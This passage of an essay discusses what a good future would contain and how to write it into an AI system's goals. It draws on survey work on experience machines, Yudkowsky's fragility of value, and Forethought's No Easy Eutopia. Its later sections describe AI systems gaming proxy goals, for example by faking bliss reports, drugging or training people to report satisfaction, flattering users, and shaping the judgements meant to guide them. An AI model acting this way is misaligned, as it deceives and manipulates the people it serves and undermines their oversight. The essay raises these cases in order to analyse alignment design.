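Someone in a virtual world could also learn a good deal there. A proof in group theory, for example, is just as valid in a virtual classroom. But she couldn't learn physics from the behaviour of virtual rocks, because they follow whatever rules the programmers chose. For that she would need instruments outside the simulation.

Contact with real people seems to matter a great deal. In a survey reported in the 2018 slides, Weijers offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 that their families and friends had all entered separate machines, so they would never see them again whether or not they accepted. Of this group, 68% thought they should accept. Both groups could have had "enhanced" imitations of the people they loved, so the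 first group's greater reluctance suggests that many of them wanted the actual people.

In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes instead that the experience of continuing a relationship matters more to people than reality does. The survey doesn't show which reading is right, because life outside would also be much lonelier once everyone had gone. But 32% would still have stayed in a world without their families, so they must have wanted something from that world besides their families' company.

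People could keep that company in a shared virtual world. Thousands already meet at any given time in VRChat, a collection of virtual spaces. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to the fulfilment people find in Second Life, an older virtual world. If the resident comforts a friend in such a world, the friend really is comforted. But she would need to know which characters were people. Someone who spent forty years married to a convincing simulation with no inner life would be in much the same position as Kagan's businessman, even if everything else she believed about the world was true.

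Lasting effects are possible in a virtual world too, but they can depend on machinery outside it. Rodley notes that neighbours in an ordinary town can still talk during a power cut, whereas a virtual town disappears for anyone who loses power, and for everyone if the servers and their backups fail. The resident's friendships and her knowledge of Greek would survive such a failure, but a virtual cathedral that she had spent thirty years building might not. She therefore has good reason to care who owns the servers and to want a say in running them.

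Nozick's deeper reality is the hardest thing for a virtual world to provide. Chalmers replies that cities are artificial too, and many people live happily in them. Rodley doesn't think this is enough, because people in cities still see the sky and feel the wind, and what they do there affects the rest of the physical world. Someone who loves a mountain partly because nobody designed it won't find that quality in a virtual copy, however good the view. A mystic might mind less, since the God she hopes to meet isn't part of the physical or the virtual landscape. Gregory could have prayed in a virtual desert, provided he knew it was virtual and nobody had programmed a response to his prayers.

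## Writing the answer into the goals of an AI system

People who decide what the resident's century should contain will probably leave much of the work to an AI system, and they must give it a goal. Human helpers need only a rough goal. A friend who agrees to make a party fun won't lock the doors to stop guests leaving early, even if nobody told her not to. A capable AI system may know just as well that the guests would object, but it will act on that knowledge only if its goal gives some weight to their objections.

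### What the goal leaves out

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of energy between the resident's bliss and her friendships, and the quality of her life is the two amounts multiplied together. With 50 units each, her life scores 2,500. The system's goal includes only bliss. If it can move five units from friendship to bliss, her life scores 55 times 45, or 2,475, and she may not notice the 1% loss. If it can move all 50, her life scores zero. The goal is equally mistaken in both cases. The system takes energy from friendship only because that energy could produce bliss, and a more powerful system can take more of it.

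The problem is worse because no instrument detects bliss directly, so a designer might tell the system to maximise *reported* bliss. Suppose giving a person an hour of real rapture takes 1,000 units of energy, and running a small program that prints "this is bliss" takes one. A system that counts only reports could get a thousand from the program with the energy it needs to get one from the person. If the designer accepts reports only from people, the system could train them to say "ten out of ten", or give them a drug that changes what they say but not what they feel. If the designer somehow makes the system count only real pleasure, the system has a reason to build hedonium.

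"Fun" is no safer as a goal. A system that learned the word from labelled photographs might produce many silly faces. A system could satisfy Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition of fun by reading telephone directories aloud.

Milder versions of this already occur. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so a system that learns from their preferences can serve them badly. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial in which people spent three weeks using chatbots that were either more or less flattering. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) adds that an AI system can become very good at satisfying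 wants it helped to create. Its users' satisfaction would then partly measure how much it had changed them.

### Complex and fragile value

Yudkowsky argues that human value is complex, because people care about many things that don't all follow from one simple principle. He also argues that it is fragile, because leaving out just one of those things can destroy nearly everything of value, though he doesn't think every omission would do so much damage. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom might spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". The resident's afternoons could include friends, music and a real discovery, but the discovery would always be the same. If contact with reality were left out instead, she might end up in an experience machine, and if consciousness were left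 out, there might be nobody left to have experiences.

Some people don't regard the loop as a loss. A commenter on *UtopiaBench*, a proposal for scoring descriptions of good futures, argues that we value variety and independence only because our reward circuits make us. On this view, if engineers could edit those circuits, then in the best future every mind would be set to "reward = 1", apart from a few AI systems that kept the machinery running. But the claim about reward circuits applies as much to pleasure as to variety. A system could also easily satisfy the instruction in the wrong way, by redefining the scale so that an ordinary day counts as 1.

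*against against boredom* objects that removing boredom would make people feel better but harm their wellbeing. It would also be unnecessary, since planners can fill the world with interesting things, just as they can prevent injuries without removing the capacity for pain. This argument is convincing, at least for a life of only a century.

Other readers doubted that an AI would lack boredom. They argued that any system that has to do science and build spaceships needs to explore, and that rivals would keep changing its environment, so it would always have more to learn. But a system with no rivals left might stop exploring, as Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would. Even while it explored, it would have no reason to give the resident anything new.

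One critic compared human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose method of scoring positions had 8,000 parts. If engineers lost them all, they could build an equally good method because they would know that the aim was to win at chess. By this analogy, our values might also be replaceable means to some simpler end. But people care about the values themselves. Evolution gave us love and curiosity because they helped to spread our genes, but hardly anyone would give them up to fill a galaxy with human DNA.

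The most serious objection is that fragility depends on extreme optimisation. When the system in the first example could move only five units, its mistake left the resident 1% worse off. A system might leave most other things alone if its goal needed only modest resources, or if it had to share power with people who wanted different things. Neither protection is certain, because several powerful systems that all ignored friendship might together leave no room for it, and anyone confident in a goal will struggle to see why a system should pursue it less.

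If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, then small differences between people's values are disastrous too. Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree about how much boredom to keep, so a future optimised completely for one of them might seem nearly worthless to the other. This is a reason to worry about anyone with the power to optimise the future that completely, including well-meaning humans.

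### How much can a human wish specify?

A designer could try to write down everything people value. One reader of Yudkowsky's posts on fun theory, writing as Roko, doubted that human preferences contain enough detail to guide a powerful optimiser for long. Roko argued that what is good depends on what people want, and that a brain can store only a finite amount of information about what it wants. The preferences a group of people shares contain even less. An AI system would soon satisfy these shared wishes, such as an end to ageing and boring jobs, and the result would be a "low grade utopia" much like Banks's Culture. After that, chance would settle the remaining choices because no preferences would be left to guide them.

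Roko tried to measure how much information one ambitious wish contains. The wish was to understand all of science, know every major book and film, and fall in love with the most compatible person in the world. Stating it took about 330 characters, or about 330 bits at roughly one bit per character, which is enough to specify the pattern of black and white squares on an 18-by-18 grid. Roko suspected that this was too low. Carl Shulman explained that the wish is short only because English and our shared concepts already carry most of the information, so a listener who had never heard of love or science would need a far longer message.

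Vladimir Nesov answered with an analogy to pi. A formula for pi fits on a small note and determines the ten-thousandth digit, though nobody could work out that digit by glancing at the note. People might similarly hold values that determine what a distant future should be like, even though they can't imagine that future. Roko replied that the hundredth digit hardly changes the value of pi, and that the hundredth day of utopia might matter as little. Roko also argued that if the outcome depended on someone's hormone levels when they made the wish, it wouldn't be what they wanted. Nesov replied that computing more digits doesn't add noise, and that if the digits arrive over time, each may matter as much on its day as the earlier ones did on theirs.

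Nesov shows that a finite mind could specify a very detailed future. It is less clear that human minds contain anything as definite as a formula. Roko imagined someone who sees a flock of birds, wonders what it would be like to be a swarm, and becomes one. If the birds had flown another way, she would have had a different future, so her values alone did not determine her future.

Roko also suggested a test designers could use to check whether a feature of the future expresses our preferences. The feature must survive small changes in our state of mind, but it must also depend on our minds to some extent, since a feature that would exist whatever we thought isn't our doing. An AI system could predict what the resident would want if she had slept badly or had met different friends, then act on the wishes that stayed the same and leave her to decide the rest.

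### A model with five factors

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles between extinction, worth 0, and the best feasible future, worth 1. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the two. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

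In the model, a future has five factors, which might be happiness, freedom, variety and so on. Each gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and none affecting the others, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. The average future is then worth ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.03. The model takes the 99.9th centile, the level that only one future in a thousand exceeds, as the best feasible future. The result changes greatly if the scores are averaged:

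| How the factors combine | Best feasible future | Half of that | Futures that reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied | 0.48 | 0.24 | about 1.5% |
| Averaged | 0.87 | 0.43 | about 69% |

Elsewhere the essay defines the best feasible future by the 99.99th centile. By that stricter standard, the shares fall to about 0.6% and 62%.

When scores are multiplied, a single low score can make the product very small. A footnote in Forethought's essay gives six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. An AI system whose goal omitted one of the five factors could likewise eliminate most of the future's value, though the omission alone need not do so. If the system raised the other four to 1 and left the fifth to chance, the average future would be worth 0.5, sixteen times as much as if all five were left to chance. But if it took the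 resources that supported the fifth factor, the value could fall to almost nothing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill chose the model's assumptions to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how likely a great future is. For example, they assume the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get freedom right may also be better at getting happiness right. If all five scores always matched, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best one, more than eight times as many as when the factors are independent.

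It is also doubtful that failing on one factor would multiply a future's value down to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that fails in one respect to a person who has everything else but suffers from severe depression or chronic pain. That person's life may be much closer to an average life than to the best ones, but few people would call it worthless. Similarly, a world of happy, free clones seems to lack something important, but a planner might reasonably value it half as much as a varied world.

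One possible flaw the essay lists is that a free and prosperous society might ban the most valuable goods because it considers them unnatural or disruptive, as most societies now ban most recreational drugs. This flaw matters particularly for mystical experience.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and *fussy* if it counts very few. As a rough guide, a view is fussy if fewer than 1% of likely futures would be mostly great by its standard, assuming people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best. An easygoing liberal would be content with the essay's common-sense utopia of free and happy people. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use would not be, because that utopia stays near Earth and leaves about 20 billion reachable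 galaxies unused.

The second person may also be fussy about how people use those galaxies. Wealth and city sizes have heavy-tailed distributions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value of different uses of resources to have one too. Suppose there are a thousand ways to use a galaxy, of which 999 are worth 1 and one is worth 1,000. A civilisation that divided its galaxies equally among all of them would achieve about 0.2% of the value it could have achieved by always choosing the best.

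They rely partly on reports of extraordinarily intense experiences, but these reports don't establish how large the differences are. They add that certainty isn't necessary, because a use of resources with a modest chance of being vastly better than the rest may still have a vastly higher expected value. The arithmetic is sound, but an AI system that followed it could stake nearly everything on a use it considered unlikely to be so good. Many people would count that as a reason not to let expected value decide.

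One way to be less fussy is to hold that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this rarely helps. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change total value only slightly, and over that small range value still grows in proportion to resources.

The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose we cap good and bad separately, so that one solar system of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit and one of terrible lives gets halfway to the lower. In a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, a single solar system of terrible lives would then cancel half of everything good. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap, an equal amount of good could balance a million galaxies of suffering, and adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole mostly great. This second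 view is easygoing, but few people would accept that result.

A designer who is unsure which view is right might give weight to several. In one of the essay's examples, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1 on every view, while common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. Common-sense utopia then averages about 0.53, so guaranteeing it would be about as good as a 54% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Other ways of putting the views on a common scale can reverse a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one, so choosing a scale is a moral decision.

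In a 2026 forum discussion, *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader accepted that most views are fussy but questioned what follows from this. The essay compares the best future to an island that a ship must find. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps moving towards better waters, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to have trouble reaching the island. Which approach is better depends on how much better the island is than the future that steady improvement would bring. Suppose that aiming for the island succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while steady improvement reliably leads to a good future. If that future is worth 1% as much as the island, aiming for the island is five times as good in expectation. If it is worth 80% as much, steady improvement is sixteen times as good.

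Moorhouse said in the same discussion that easygoing views are "not totally doomed". Someone might be satisfied if their own part of the universe goes as they wish and nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. He also warned against picturing a future worth 0.00001 as barren. The joy and discovery in it would be real, and it could be far better than the world today. An AI system whose goal treated such a future as nearly worthless would give it up for a slightly better chance of the best one.

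### What researchers and developers propose now

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think work on AI has focused too much on preventing harm. They compare it to psychology before researchers began to study what makes lives go well. A system may refuse every dangerous request and still do little for the people who use it. They want AI systems to support flourishing, a broad idea of a good life that includes health, relationships, meaning and character. But they argue that flourishing is too varied to reduce to a single reward signal.

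The proposal is less ambitious than Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition because it doesn't assume that everyone's values would converge. Users and communities would choose what their own systems should encourage. An AI tutor might earn credit for helping a student finish a task only if the student also became better able to do it alone. A parent could buy a set of values for home schooling from an educational charity and add it to a general-purpose model. This would protect people from having one company's idea of the good life imposed on them, but it might not protect children whose parents choose badly.

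Ruan and colleagues try to measure flourishing along six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The spiritual dimension covers meaning, inner peace and connection to something larger than oneself, whether or not a person is religious, so it would include mystical experience. But a survey question about inner peace could easily miss an hour of terrifying revelation that a person treasured for life.

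Their simplest formula multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds the results. They divide the improvement in flourishing by its cost to get a "return on flourishing". This ratio would be a risky target, because a system that maximised it would choose a project that gains one unit for a cost of 0.1 (a score of 10) over one that gains 100 units for a cost of 50 (a score of 2).

The paper does not present the ratio as a ready-made reward function. An intervention should also pass several checks, including that no important dimension falls below an agreed minimum and that no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. In one example, AI raises a company's output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the work even if the overall score were positive. These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the paper's proposal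 to add flourishing to profit in an AI system's objective and let it become the dominant term as abundance grows.

AI companies have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, runs to about eighty pages and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. The character it describes includes curiosity, honesty, care and open-mindedness. OpenAI added the instructions "love humanity, be curious, be warm" to its equivalent, the Model Spec, in December 2025. A model with such traits could be a good companion for the resident, but the traits do not settle whether she should spend her century in prayer or in a boat. Laukkonen and colleagues want later versions to include specific goals for flourishing and to say which traditions should shape a model's ideas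 of virtue and meaning.

Current models seem weakest on those subjects. Ruan and colleagues report that the 28 models tested on the Flourishing AI Benchmark showed particular limitations in faith and spirituality, character, and meaning and purpose.

A fuller picture of a good future is harder to find. For *UtopiaBench*, an AI model scored descriptions of the future on how good, specific and plausible they were. It gave the top score to "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The benchmark's creator did not consider the essay a great vision of utopia. One reader complained that it covers separate aspects of life without combining them into a coherent world, and another that it skips how anyone solved the problems along the way. This disagreement is a small example of why a designer shouldn't simply tell a system to create whatever future a model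 rates highest.

### Four designs compared

A designer could give an AI system a single quantity to maximise, a weighted list of goods, a list with minimum levels, or a procedure for finding out what people want. Suppose the system must choose between two futures for the resident's town, scored on Ruan and colleagues' six dimensions. In future A, relationships score 0.10 and the other five dimensions score 0.98. In future B, all six score 0.75.

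| Design | Future A | Future B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single quantity (emotional wellbeing) | 0.98 | 0.75 | A |
| Weighted list (equal weights) | 0.83 | 0.75 | A |
| List with a minimum of 0.5 for each item | Fails | Passes | B |
| Procedure | – | – | Whichever the townspeople would choose once they understood both |

A single quantity, such as pleasure, is the easiest goal to state. If hedonism is right, an AI system that maximized a true measure of pleasure would sacrifice nothing of value. But people who value other things could lose almost everything they care about, and so could hedonists if the system measured only reported pleasure.

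A weighted list is less safe than it looks, because the highest total can come from putting everything into one dimension. Suppose the system has 600 units of resources, each unit improves any dimension equally, and emotional wellbeing has a weight of 0.20 while the other five dimensions have 0.16 each. Dividing the resources equally scores 100, but spending them all on emotional wellbeing scores 120. This happens less if each extra unit does less good than the last, and a different formula can also prevent it. The Flourishing AI Benchmark uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so one very low score lowers the result sharply. By that measure, future A scores 0.67 and future B still scores 0.75.

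With a minimum of 50 units for each dimension, the system would put 250 units into the other five dimensions and the remaining 350 into emotional wellbeing. The resident would keep some friends, but the system would never give her more friendship than the minimum. So the minimums have to be high enough to live with permanently, which is difficult if the best friendships are far better than anyone now knows. The minimums also protect only what is on the list, so if nobody thought to include awe or being able to fail, the system could trade either one away entirely.

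A procedure is the only one of the four that can recover a forgotten item, because people can notice that it is missing and ask for it. This works only if the system leaves them able to notice. If its reward depended on their approval, it would have an incentive to make them easy to please, and someone whose boredom it had removed wouldn't complain about repeating the same experience. The designer would need to keep the system from influencing the judgements it was supposed to follow, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

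The last two designs can work together. A town could set minimum levels for safety, friendship and freedom now, and use a procedure to revise them as people learn more. It could also forbid the system from making any change that people couldn't later reverse, including changes to their own minds. A strict maximiser would consider this caution wasteful, because every year of discussion is a year without hedonium. But the town could still add prayer if the resident found at thirty that the list had left it out.
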